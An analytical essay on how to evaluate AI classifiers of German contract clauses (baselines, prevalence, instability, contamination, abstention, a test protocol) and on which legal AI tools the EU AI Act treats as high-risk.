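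The last option is to grade the reasons a model gives. A lawyer can then accept either answer on a doubtful clause, as long as the argument is sound and applies to the clause. This would have shown that GPT-3.5 cited problems that the consumer clauses did not have. But someone has to grade the answers of each new model, whereas labels can be reused without further work.

Graders also need to agree on what counts as a good reason. Namazov and colleagues found little guidance on this in the literature. Their experts first worked through three decisions separately, then discussed their differences and revised the instructions, for example by defining more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Good reasons don't guarantee the right result, as the test of GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases showed.

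### Labels that expire

A correct label can also become wrong a year after a lawyer writes it. Some German companies give employees virtual options, which promise a cash payment if, for example, the company is sold. Employees earn the options gradually by staying at the company, which is called "vesting". In 2008, according to a presentation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Federal Labour Court still allowed clauses under which options lapsed as soon as the employee resigned.

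The Munich Regional Labour Court followed that ruling in February 2024 (Gesetze Bayern, 2024). It held that the employer was taking away only a chance of profit, not wages the employee had already earned. The employee had also lost in the lower court, but the Munich judges allowed a further appeal.

On 19 March 2025, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) decided the same case the other way. In *10 AZR 67/24* (2025), it held that a standard term cancelling vested virtual options as soon as the employee resigns unreasonably disadvantages the employee and is therefore ineffective. The court now regarded the options as payment for work done while they vested. The law firm Oppenhoff told clients in its *Newsflash* (2025) that the court had "abandoned its previous case law", and CMS, in *Mitarbeiterbeteiligung*, expected that many companies would have to revise their schemes.

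A lawyer who labelled such a clause valid in 2024 had good grounds, but a model that gives the same answer today is wrong. Unless someone updates the dataset, it will count the correct answer as an error.

A dataset is easier to update if each label has a date and a reason. When the Federal Labour Court abandons an old ruling, the maintainers can search for every label that relied on it. The employment dataset briefly explains why each void or unfair clause was labelled that way but gives no explanation for valid clauses, even though those are the ones whose labels a stricter ruling would change. The lawyers who labelled AGB-DE could add comments explaining their decisions, but they asked that the comments not be published.

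### Does every clause have a right answer?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether hard cases have right answers. Ronald Dworkin, whom Steging and Zbiegień cite, held that they do in principle, and that proper interpretation can find them. On this view, if two lawyers disagree about whether a payment period is unreasonably long, at least one of them is mistaken. Floro and colleagues refer to H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of uncertainty. On a strong version of that view, a clause in the penumbra is neither valid nor void until a court decides.

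Legal practice gives Dworkin some support. The Federal Labour Court applied its new interpretation to a clause that the employer had written under the old case law, as if the clause had always been void. The Strasbourg judges' votes were unanimous 93% of the time, which also suggests that most cases that reach a decision are not hard in this sense. Supporters of the other view can reply that a court has to treat its answer as having always been the law because it is deciding a dispute about the past. They can also point out that some legislators choose words like "unreasonable" in order to leave the decision to the courts.

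If every clause has a right answer, a disputed label may be a mistake, and researchers should spend money on correcting it. They can ask more experts, examine the reasons on each side and revise the label if the model's argument is better. A model could then be right even where all the lawyers were wrong, and its score should include the hard clauses.

If some clauses have no answer yet, marking a model down for choosing either side is arbitrary. Researchers should score it only on the settled clauses and test separately whether it recognises the others as open. A model that confidently calls an open clause valid or void would fail the second test. The accuracy score alone would overstate the model's reliability, because it would leave out the clauses for which people most need a lawyer.

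Scoring settled and disputed clauses separately makes sense even for someone who agrees with Dworkin, because researchers still depend on experts and courts to find the right answer. Separate scores require at least two independent labels per clause, which AGB-DE does not have. A second lawyer's opinion on the 755 test clauses would probably cost less than 22,000 euros, based on the project's average of 29 euros per clause, which also covers collecting the contracts.

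## What do test scores show, and what do they hide?

On the German employment clauses, a program that calls every clause valid scores about as well as GPT-4o did without any legal texts. GPT-4o is far more useful when given the lawyers' guidelines, but if void clauses were as rare as they are in ordinary consumer contracts, more than half of the clauses it flagged as void would probably be valid. Most published scores also come from a single run with one prompt wording, and a different run or wording can change a clause's label.

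### A program that always answers "valid"

Of the 891 employment clauses, 697 are valid, so a program that ignores the text and always answers "valid" is right 78% of the time. Its F1 score is 0.88 for valid clauses and zero for the other two labels. The weighted average is 0.88 × 697/891, or about 0.69, and the macro average is 0.88/3, or about 0.29. The table compares these figures with the scores Wardas and Matthes published.

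| Model | Weighted F1: no law | Weighted F1: guidelines | Macro F1: no law | Macro F1: guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Grok-2 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

When the models were given no legal texts, only GPT-4o had a higher weighted score than the program, and only by 0.01. Even with the guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 had a lower weighted score than the program, although it found 98% of the void clauses. The program finds none, so it is useless to a reviewer despite its higher score.

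The share of correct labels is no better as a measure. The recall figures imply that the program and GPT-4o with the guidelines both labelled about 78% of the clauses correctly, so GPT-4o's advantage lies entirely in which clauses it got right.

The effect is stronger in AGB-DE, where always answering "valid" is right for 718 of the 755 test clauses (95%). When Braun changed the question from "void or valid?" to "is the clause void?", the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43% to 92%, but only because the model almost stopped flagging clauses as void.

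### Precision when void clauses are rarer

About 12.6% of the employment clauses are void. This share, called the prevalence, affects precision even if the model itself stays the same.

GPT-4o with the guidelines found about 90 of the 112 void clauses. Its precision was 0.67, so it flagged about 134 clauses, of which about 44 were not void. The dataset contains 779 clauses that are not void, so the false-alarm rate was about 6%.

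Now suppose the model reviews 10,000 clauses, of which 4.8% are void, as in AGB-DE, and makes errors at the same rates. It finds 384 of the 480 void clauses and wrongly flags about 540 of the other 9,520. Its precision is 384/(384 + 540), or about 42%. The table repeats the calculation for the other models with the guidelines.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 12.6% void | Precision at 4.8% void |
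|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 5.7% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 7.3% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 8.0% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Grok-2 | 0.82 | 11.8% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 13.5% | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The error rates might differ on other contracts. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms were probably clauses that the lawyers had labelled unfair, a category AGB-DE doesn't have, so its false-alarm rate on consumer clauses could be lower. Its recall could also be lower, because the lawyers wrote the guidelines for the void clauses in the test.

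Prevalence also affects which model a lawyer should choose. Wardas and Matthes suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may be preferable to GPT-4o because missing a void clause is the greatest risk. On their data, DeepSeek-R1 missed about 20 fewer void clauses and raised about 61 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed clause does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. Among the 10,000 clauses of which 4.8% are void, it would miss about 86 fewer and raise about 750 more false alarms. A missed clause would then have to do almost nine times as much harm for DeepSeek-R1 to be the better choice. That may well be true for a lawyer who is liable for an oversight, but the F1 score doesn't show whether it is.

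### From single clauses to whole contracts

People usually want a review of a whole contract. The contracts in AGB-DE have an average of 40 clauses, about two of them void. If a model finds 80% of void clauses and its errors are independent, it finds both in 64% of contracts with two void clauses (0.80 × 0.80). It finds only one in 32% and neither in 4%.

At a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, the model would also wrongly flag about two of the other 38 clauses. Only about 11% of contracts would have no false alarms, and the model would get every clause right in about 7%. A lawyer could remove the false alarms by rereading only the flagged clauses, about four instead of 40, but would still miss at least one void clause in about a third of the contracts.

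Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads one complicated liability clause is likely to misread the next. In the extreme case, where it always finds both void clauses or neither, it would find both in 80% of contracts and miss both in 20%. Researchers can't tell from the published scores for single clauses where a model lies between independence and this extreme. They would have to test complete contracts and report how many the model reviewed without missing anything.

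### How much of a score is chance?

A different set of void clauses would have produced a somewhat different recall. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is roughly 0.72 to 0.86 for a recall of 0.80 measured on 112 void clauses, and about 0.59 to 0.74 for GPT-4o's precision of 0.67.

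These intervals are too narrow because they treat every clause as a separate piece of evidence. The 112 void clauses fall into 24 groups, and the clauses within each group are void for the same reason. If a model always recognised either all the clauses in a group or none, the test would in effect contain only 24 cases, and the interval for recall would widen to about 0.60 to 0.91. The correct width is probably somewhere between that and the original.

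The AGB-DE test set has only 37 void clauses. BERT found 21 of them on the reduced set, a recall of 0.57 with an interval from 0.41 to 0.71. GPT-2 found 16, with a recall interval from 0.29 to 0.59. A difference of five clauses is too small to show that BERT would find more void clauses in other contracts. BERT's lead in F1 score, 0.54 against 0.52, is also too small to show that it would score higher on them.

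When two models label the same clauses, researchers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the clauses that one model got right and the other got wrong. McNemar's test does this, and Braun used it to check whether changes in wording had a real effect.

### Asking the same question again

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but some variation can remain. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions, 20 times each, at temperature zero. Each question summarised a US appeal on which the judges had split two to one, and asked which party should win.

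Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. Wardas and Matthes used the same versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the employment clauses, and ran each model once under each condition. The answers there were probably more stable, because most contract clauses are easier than a case that divided an appeal court. Overall scores may hardly change between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but an employer could still be told that a clause is valid in one run and void in another.

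A legal expert read pairs of contradictory model answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same interests, for example when assessing whether a restriction on speech went further than necessary. German law on standard terms requires the same kind of judgement to decide whether a disadvantage is unreasonable.

Newer models seem more stable, at least where the law gives a clear answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested whether models follow the law or their sympathy for a party. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs, and GPT-4o in 90%. The paper also discusses the objection that repeated runs are not independent samples. Running one model a hundred times shows how consistent its answers are, but it doesn't provide a hundred legal opinions or enlarge a small set of clauses.

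An answer can stay the same across repeated runs and still be wrong. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about the AI Act to a specialised version of ChatGPT and to the standard version, three times each. The specialised version scored 0.97 for consistency and the standard version 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no meaningful differences between runs. Yet a lawyer specialising in AI regulation found that only 71% and 70% of their answers, respectively, matched the expected ones.

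More detailed instructions can make answers more consistent. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), models repeatedly drafted documents required by EU data protection law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistency score between runs rose from 0.51 with the vaguest prompt to 0.77 with the most detailed one, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.49 to 0.77. If a user leaves out the date of a contract, or doesn't say whether the customer is a consumer, the model can fill the gap differently each time.

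### Asking in other words

The changes in wording that altered the labels on the AGB-DE clauses were part of a larger experiment. Braun tested whether language models show acquiescence bias, the human tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The experiment used 7,595 questions about legal texts from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun asked each question in five wordings, which were neutral, yes-or-no, "do you agree?", "don't you agree?" and "do you disagree?".

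In English, the models leaned towards "no" instead. When a choice between two options was reworded as a yes-or-no question, they rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often, depending on the model.

The Polish answers, like the German ones, did not all shift in the same direction. Llama 3.3 70B also gave contradictory answers. It answered yes for 331 of the 755 German clauses when asked whether it agreed that they were void, but no for only 75 when asked whether it disagreed. The two numbers would have matched if its answers had been consistent.

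Some of these differences may be random, because Braun ran the models at a temperature of 1.0. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends also repeating the original question and counting only the additional disagreement caused by the new wording. In its tests of 25 models that grade other texts, rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, though the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

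In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models to decide Strasbourg cases, then reworded the question without changing its meaning or the facts. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The test covered only 30 cases and five small open models, so larger models may well do better.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models whether 138 scenarios were covered by a term, using nine wordings. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording produced a different answer from the others. This figure overstates the problem, because a single awkward wording is enough to change the result, and the most frequent cause was asking whether the model disagreed. The paper also warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. An employer who wants to keep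 a clause could do this, and the final answer would look like an ordinary legal assessment.

### Clauses the model has already seen

If a model's training data included a test's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well by remembering them. *Hubble* (2025) introduces a set of models for studying memorisation and cites earlier work showing that language models do better on datasets released before their training data's cutoff date than on later ones.

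Both German datasets are freely available online, so any new model may have been trained on the lawyers' labels. The early results are probably unaffected by this. According to Braun and Matthes, GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, before the lawyers had finished labelling AGB-DE. On the employment clauses, GPT-4o found only 27% of the void clauses when it was given no legal texts, which would be surprising if it had memorised the labels. A high score from a 2026 model on the same clauses would be harder to interpret.

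Researchers can check for signs that a model has memorised a benchmark. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of a tax-law benchmark, presents a model with several versions of a test item and asks it to pick the one in the published dataset. A model that often picks correctly has probably seen the data. The test corrects for the tendency of some models to choose an option because of its position, such as the first in a list. The study also introduces new test cases with the same legal structure.

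Another method is to remove the information a model needs to reason. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only the citation of a US case and asked which of five summaries described its holding (the legal rule the court applied). The strongest models were right about three times in four, so they must have known the cases already. But replacing the names and citations in the full passages reduced scores by at most 5.7 percentage points, which suggests the models could also answer correctly without recognising the case.

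Contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, distorts scores more when it includes the lawyers' labels than when it includes only the clauses. Companies copy standard clauses from one another, so even a new contract contains sentences that appeared many times in the training data. Familiar wording therefore helps the model with real contracts as well as on the test, but it won't have the lawyers' labels for those contracts.

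### Models that may decline to answer

The clause tests required a label for every clause, so they can't show whether a model recognises the clauses it should leave to a lawyer. Demir tested this ability on US court opinions, replacing the correct summary with one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and adding the option "none of these" to every question.

When a question had no correct summary to choose, general-purpose language models of October 2026 still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81% of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, and larger models might abstain more often.

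Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong summary in 30% of the questions that had no correct answer, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had one. Users can adjust this balance by setting how probable "none of these" must be before the tool abstains.

Two models can also check each other. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the other questions to a person. Wrong answers fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct summary was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A similar system for contract clauses would send a lawyer the clauses on which the models disagreed. A test of it should report both how many clauses the lawyer has to read and how many errors remain among the rest.

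### A test protocol

A company or consumer organisation could test in eight steps whether it can rely on a legal classifier. None of the published studies on German clauses included all eight.

1. Collect contracts dated after the model's training data ended, and keep the labels offline. To measure a recall of about 0.80 to within five percentage points, the test needs roughly 250 void clauses. At AGB-DE's prevalence, that means labelling more than 5,000 clauses, which would cost about 150,000 euros at that project's average of 29 euros each. It is cheaper to measure recall on void clauses gathered from many sources and the false-alarm rate on a sample of ordinary contracts. The void clauses must then include inconspicuous ones, or the recall will look too high. Raina and colleagues took this step in part by using recent Strasbourg judgments.

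2. Have several lawyers label each clause independently, including some who usually act for the other side. In both German datasets, two lawyers labelled only an initial sample together. Language models are a poor substitute. In the study by Sillberg and colleagues, a preliminary assessment made with the help of a language model put the specialised assistant at 90%, before the lawyer reduced this to 71%. GPT-4o was also much more generous than the examiners when it graded a Polish legal exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025).

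3. Score a simple baseline on the same clauses. This should include a program that always gives the most common answer, and preferably a cheap trained classifier. Braun and Matthes included a support vector machine. Wardas and Matthes compared their results only with the same models working without legal texts. Raina and colleagues reported what always answering "violation" would score.

4. Ask lawyers who did not write the labels to review the same clauses with the same legal materials, and record how long they take. Neither German clause study did this, though Nagl and colleagues made a similar comparison with exam cases.

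5. Report the results for each type of clause, with the number of void clauses behind each figure. Braun and Matthes did this by topic, but a model that found one of about four void liability clauses could have a true recall anywhere between 5% and 70%. Wardas and Matthes reported results for each label but not for each topic, although their published logs would allow others to calculate them.

6. Run every clause several times, both with the same prompt and with reworded ones, and report how many labels change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeated each question 20 times, and Braun used five wordings. A test of a finished product should use the wordings its customers are likely to type.

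7. Let the model decline to answer, and count wrong labels and unnecessary referrals to a lawyer separately. Demir adds them up after giving a wrong answer one, five or ten times the weight of an unnecessary referral. Those weights are only illustrations, and the organisation has to choose one that fits its own risks.

8. Repeat the test whenever the law or the model changes. *Judge AI* (2026) reran its experiment on newer models after readers objected that the first results came from one outdated model. It rejects the idea of waiting for a final version, because judges and lawyers already use these systems. For changes in the law, a short list of clauses whose answer has been reversed is enough for a first check. It could include the ban on assigning wages, once in a contract from 2020 and once in a contract from 2022, and a clause that cancels vested virtual options when an employee resigns.

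## Which legal classification tools does EU law treat as high-risk?

Under the AI Act, a legal classifier is high-risk if its provider intends it to help a judge establish the facts, interpret the law or apply the law to the facts. The same program is outside that category when a law firm uses it to review contracts or a consumer authority uses it to search for void clauses. The Act separately lists AI systems used in some decisions by other public bodies, such as those on benefits and asylum. The duties for all these high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027.

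### The list in Annex III

Article 6(2) of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The list is exhaustive, so an unlisted use is not high-risk under this provision, however much harm an error could do. The AI Act compliance checkers, for example, are not listed.

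The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, give the most detailed interpretation of the list. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the classifications in the May draft could still change.

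The law behind the draft has hardly changed since then. The amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added three paragraphs on product safety to Article 6 but did not change the uses listed in Annex III.

A program must also be an AI system, which means it must infer from its input how to generate an output. Trained classifiers and language models do this. A short, hand-written list of keywords probably does not, so a court could use one to flag void clauses without triggering the high-risk rules, even if it missed far more of them than a language model would. More elaborate hand-written systems may still count as AI. The July amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a new list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

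The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would consider all of this material together. If a company sells a legal assistant for every kind of legal work and does not consistently exclude courts, use by courts counts as intended, particularly where it is feasible and foreseeable. Excluding judges in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows a judge using the product. On this reading, a general-purpose chatbot could also be high-risk, because it can draft a judgment and its maker may advertise it for almost anything.

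### Tools for judges

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret the facts and the law, and to apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems that do the same in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

The Act does not define "judicial authority". The European Commission takes it to mean mainly courts and judges, and draws on the Court of Justice's criteria, such as independence and the power to make binding decisions. Bodies that manage the courts do not qualify, and neither do competition and data protection authorities when they act as administrative bodies. A court that reviews those authorities' decisions does qualify. Public prosecutors normally come under the separate entries for law enforcement, but may also count as judicial authorities if they are sufficiently independent.

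The point extends to anyone who works on a court's behalf. If a court commissions a firm to analyse a case file and the firm uses an AI system, that use counts as the court's. The same may apply to a court-appointed expert who works under the court's instructions and control, but not to an expert hired by one of the parties.

Point 8(a) joins researching the law and applying it with "and", but the Commission reads them as alternatives, so a system that helps with either is covered. This reading makes the category considerably wider, though the Court of Justice could read the text more strictly. The Commission also describes applying the law as "subsumption" and includes assessing single elements of a case. A program that told a judge only whether a clause was a standard term, the first step in the example of the ban on assigning wages, would therefore be covered even if the judge worked out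 the rest.

Recital 61 in the Act's explanatory preamble justifies the category by the effect such systems can have on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. It excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as removing names from judgments. The Commission's examples of systems outside the category include software that transcribes hearings and a chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines. Yet someone given a wrong deadline can lose a claim, and the Commission acknowledges that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights. The category depends on how close a tool comes to judicial reasoning, which is only a rough guide to how much harm its errors do.

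### Searching, suggesting and sorting

A program that searches case law by keyword or area of law is generally outside point 8(a). A program that analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, and no exemption is available.

Modern search tools fall between these two examples. The Commission would exempt a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. But it regards a system as probably high-risk if it suggests precedents "on the basis of presented facts of a case". Suppose a judge enters the facts of a case in which an employer cancelled vested virtual options when an employee resigned. The first result is the Federal Labour Court's ruling of March 2025, with a summary stating that contract terms allowing this are ineffective. The provider would call this a search, yet the program has selected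 a precedent based on the facts and almost answered the legal question in the case. The Commission does not explain in the draft which description should prevail.

A system that only labels incoming claims as contract or inheritance cases is not high-risk. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it is high-risk, even if court staff review the recommendation. The only exception is for technical checks. Software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload is outside point 8(a), but the Commission might decide differently if the software also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction.

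Researchers have proposed ranking applications to the Strasbourg court by how likely they are to involve a violation. If a court in an EU country used a model to rank cases this way, the model would probably be high-risk, because the Commission does not consider scoring or ranking a merely procedural task.

### The filter for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it meets one of four conditions. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

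| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting claims by area of law | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" for the decision |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the style of a judgment that a judge has drafted | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from them | Pointing out, after an official has decided, that similar cases ended differently | Working out criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
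| Preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions that are generally relevant | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system is exempt if it meets any one of the four conditions, but the Commission wants them all interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. There is no separate test of how risky the system is, so its accuracy does not affect whether it is exempt. A program that sorts claims can be exempt even if it misfiles one in five, but a drafting program cannot, even if it is almost perfect.

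The second condition allows some tools that check a judge's work. Suppose a judge has drafted a judgment that upholds a ban on assigning wages. A program could compare the draft with the file and flag that the draft omits the date of the contract. The Commission treats a similar example as an improvement to completed work, provided that the program does not suggest how to answer the open question. A program that indicated that the clause was void would go beyond such an improvement.

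The filter does not apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting whether a claimant is trustworthy is therefore profiling, unlike classifying a contract clause.

Providers also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into modules. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision in an individual case, the Commission assesses them as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that each complete one step and pass on the result. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into that output.

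Each provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before marketing the system, it must record the intended purpose, the condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

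The July amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, shortened the registration. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider their system exempt. A person whose case went through a court's sorting program could look up which condition for exemption the provider relied on, but only an authority could request the full reasoning.

### Why a judge's review does not change the category

The European Commission categorises a program by what it is for, so having a judge check every suggestion does not change its category. A program that proposes whether a clause is void helps to apply the law even if the judge is free to disagree. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is narrow or preparatory.

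The wording of the Act supports the view that human review alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Point 8(a) covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, which presupposes that a judge makes the decision. Recital 61 adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". If human review were enough to exempt a system, the category would include almost no AI systems that courts can lawfully use.

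The Act makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems and does not accept it as a reason to avoid those duties, partly because a judge with hundreds of similar cases may quickly approve a plausible but wrong suggestion. The test of GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases suggests that a thorough explanation would not reveal the error.

### One classifier, eight users

The table shows whether point 8(a) covers a classifier that labels an online shop's late-payment fee as void, assuming the provider supplies the classifier for the use described.

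| User | Covered by point 8(a)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge deciding a customer's claim | Yes | A court is applying the law to a case |
| Firm that the court commissions to analyse the file | Yes | It works on the court's behalf |
| Lawyer for the shop or the customer | No | The lawyer acts for a party |
| Consumer authority investigating the shop | No | It acts as an administrative body |
| Arbitrator whose award binds both sides | Yes | The outcome has legal effects |
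| Complaints board whose decision binds only the shop | Yes | Binding one side is enough |
| Mediator whose proposal either side may reject | Usually no | The proposal has no legal effect by itself |
| Customer who asks before any dispute | No | No court or dispute resolution body is involved |

A judge and a shop's lawyer might paste the same clause into the same model and get the same wrong answer. Courts in the EU have a particular need for such a tool because the *Pannon* judgment requires them to examine consumer terms for unfairness even if nobody asks. A consumer's lawyer could run the same check before the hearing with a program outside point 8(a).

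The provider's intended purpose also matters when someone uses a product in an unexpected way. If a company sells a contract reviewer only to law firms, and all its material makes this clear, the product does not become high-risk because a judge privately tries it. But if a court adopts it for deciding cases, the court or the ministry responsible may have changed its intended purpose. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose in this way can become the provider and take on its duties.

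From 2 December 2027, the original company will have to give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Most companies that sell to law firms will probably include such a statement. A court that wants to adapt one of their products would then have to show that the product meets the Act's requirements, without a right to the company's help.

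### Binding and non-binding dispute resolution

In alternative dispute resolution, an impartial body such as an arbitrator, mediator or ombudsman deals with a dispute outside the courts. The Act treats these bodies like courts only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Arbitral awards generally have such effects. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, but the parties can ask a court to make it enforceable, and the Commission leaves such cases to national law.

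According to the draft, a high-risk classification has the same effect throughout the EU, but it depends on whether national law makes a decision binding. This creates a difficulty for anyone who sells the same classifier in several countries. A single body may even produce both binding and non-binding decisions, depending on what the parties want. A cautious provider would treat the classifier as high-risk unless it can limit its use to non-binding procedures.

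A non-binding recommendation can also settle a dispute in practice. A customer arguing over a small fee may well accept a complaints board's proposal because going to court would cost more than the fee. Recent amendments to the EU directive on alternative dispute resolution will provide some protection in consumer disputes. The dispute resolution body will have to tell the parties if it uses automated means in deciding the dispute, and they will be able to request a human review of the outcome. These rules will apply even if the software is not AI.

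### OLGA and Frauke

German courts have tested tools for large groups of similar claims. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart worked with IBM on OLGA, an assistant for appeals by diesel owners who sued carmakers over manipulated emissions. OLGA extracts information from the files and groups similar cases so judges can find and handle them together.

Frauke, another IBM project, was meant for the Local Court in Frankfurt, which receives many claims about delayed and cancelled flights at the city's airport. It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' submissions, and helps the judge assemble a judgment from prewritten passages.

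The Commission's draft describes a hypothetical system that closely resembles these tools. In repetitive cases, it extracts the facts and groups the claims, searches earlier decisions for similar cases, and prepares suggestions and text for the judgment. Under the draft, the system as a whole is high-risk. If it only extracted the facts and grouped the claims, it could be exempt because that step is preparatory.

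OLGA would therefore probably qualify for the filter as long as it only extracts information and groups cases. It might not qualify if each group came with a suggested outcome. Suppose OLGA put an appeal in the group "engine type X, bought after the scandal became public", and judges had a standard text dismissing all the appeals in that group. The grouping would then largely determine the outcome of the appeal, even though OLGA never recommended one. So whether OLGA qualifies also depends on how judges use its groups.

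Frauke is closer to the decision and is more likely to be high-risk. The Commission allows no exemption for its example of a system that drafts small claims decisions from structured data and templates. Frauke could arguably be exempt if the judge first decides every disputed point, such as whether a storm excuses the airline, and the program only inserts the matching passage and the flight number, since that resembles clerical work. But if the program proposes the passage from the facts it has extracted, it helps to apply the law.

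### ARBUZ and a law firm's contract reviewer

The Polish Office of Competition and Consumer Protection uses ARBUZ to search standard contracts for clauses that may be abusive, and its staff examine what the tool finds. The models tested on AGB-DE perform essentially the same task as ARBUZ. Point 8(a) does not cover ARBUZ because the Office is an administrative body.

Until 2016, a court in Warsaw decided whether standard terms were abusive in general, without a dispute involving a particular customer. The head of Poland's consumer authority now makes these decisions, and companies can appeal to the court. A program like ARBUZ would be high-risk if it helped the court decide such an appeal, but it is not high-risk when it helps the authority prepare the original decision.

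Point 8(a) also does not cover a law firm's contract reviewer or a program that helps lawyers write court submissions. Another Annex III entry is relevant to employment contracts. It includes systems that make decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships". Read literally, this could cover a program that chooses the clauses in an employer's standard contract. That reading seems too broad for a tool that checks a template, because the tool assesses a text and not an individual worker. A program that proposed different terms for different employees would be much closer to the entry.

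How often these tools are right does not affect whether they count as high-risk, so a change in accuracy would neither remove Frauke from the category nor bring ARBUZ into it. Public descriptions of the three official tools tend to focus on the work the tools save and give little data for calculating precision or recall.

### Benefits, asylum and other official decisions

An authority's system that falls outside point 8(a) may still fall under another entry in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Point 7(c) covers those that help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints. Separate entries cover systems used by police and prosecutors, including one for systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence.

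Many of these systems are legal classifiers too. To decide on a housing benefit, an official compares a family's income and rent with the conditions in a statute, and a model that does the same performs subsumption. The filter will often not apply because the model evaluates the applicant's economic situation, which is profiling. A program that only lists the relevant provisions and internal guidelines for the official could be exempt as a preparatory tool.

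The entries also apply when an authority hires a private company to do part of the work. They do not cover all official decisions. For example, no entry clearly covers a model that assesses whether a planned garage meets the building rules, although an error could cost the owner more than a wrong decision on a small benefit.

### Where do people meet these tools?

There is a good argument for classifying systems by their use. A wrong label in a judgment binds the parties, who had no say in which program the judge used, whereas a lawyer's label is an opinion that the other side can dispute. Regulating the model would also apply the same rules to a court's drafting system and a student's study aid. Assessing a high-risk system can cost thousands of euros, and providers of cheap contract checkers might withdraw them if they had to pay for an assessment.

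However, most people who rely on a legal classifier will do so outside court. An employee who asks a chatbot about the ban on assigning wages may accept its answer and never see a judge. A company can apply the wrong label to thousands of contracts, most of which nobody will challenge. In court, the opposing lawyer can point out a mistake and a higher court can correct it. The employee has neither safeguard, so an unregulated tool may cause more uncorrected errors than a regulated one.

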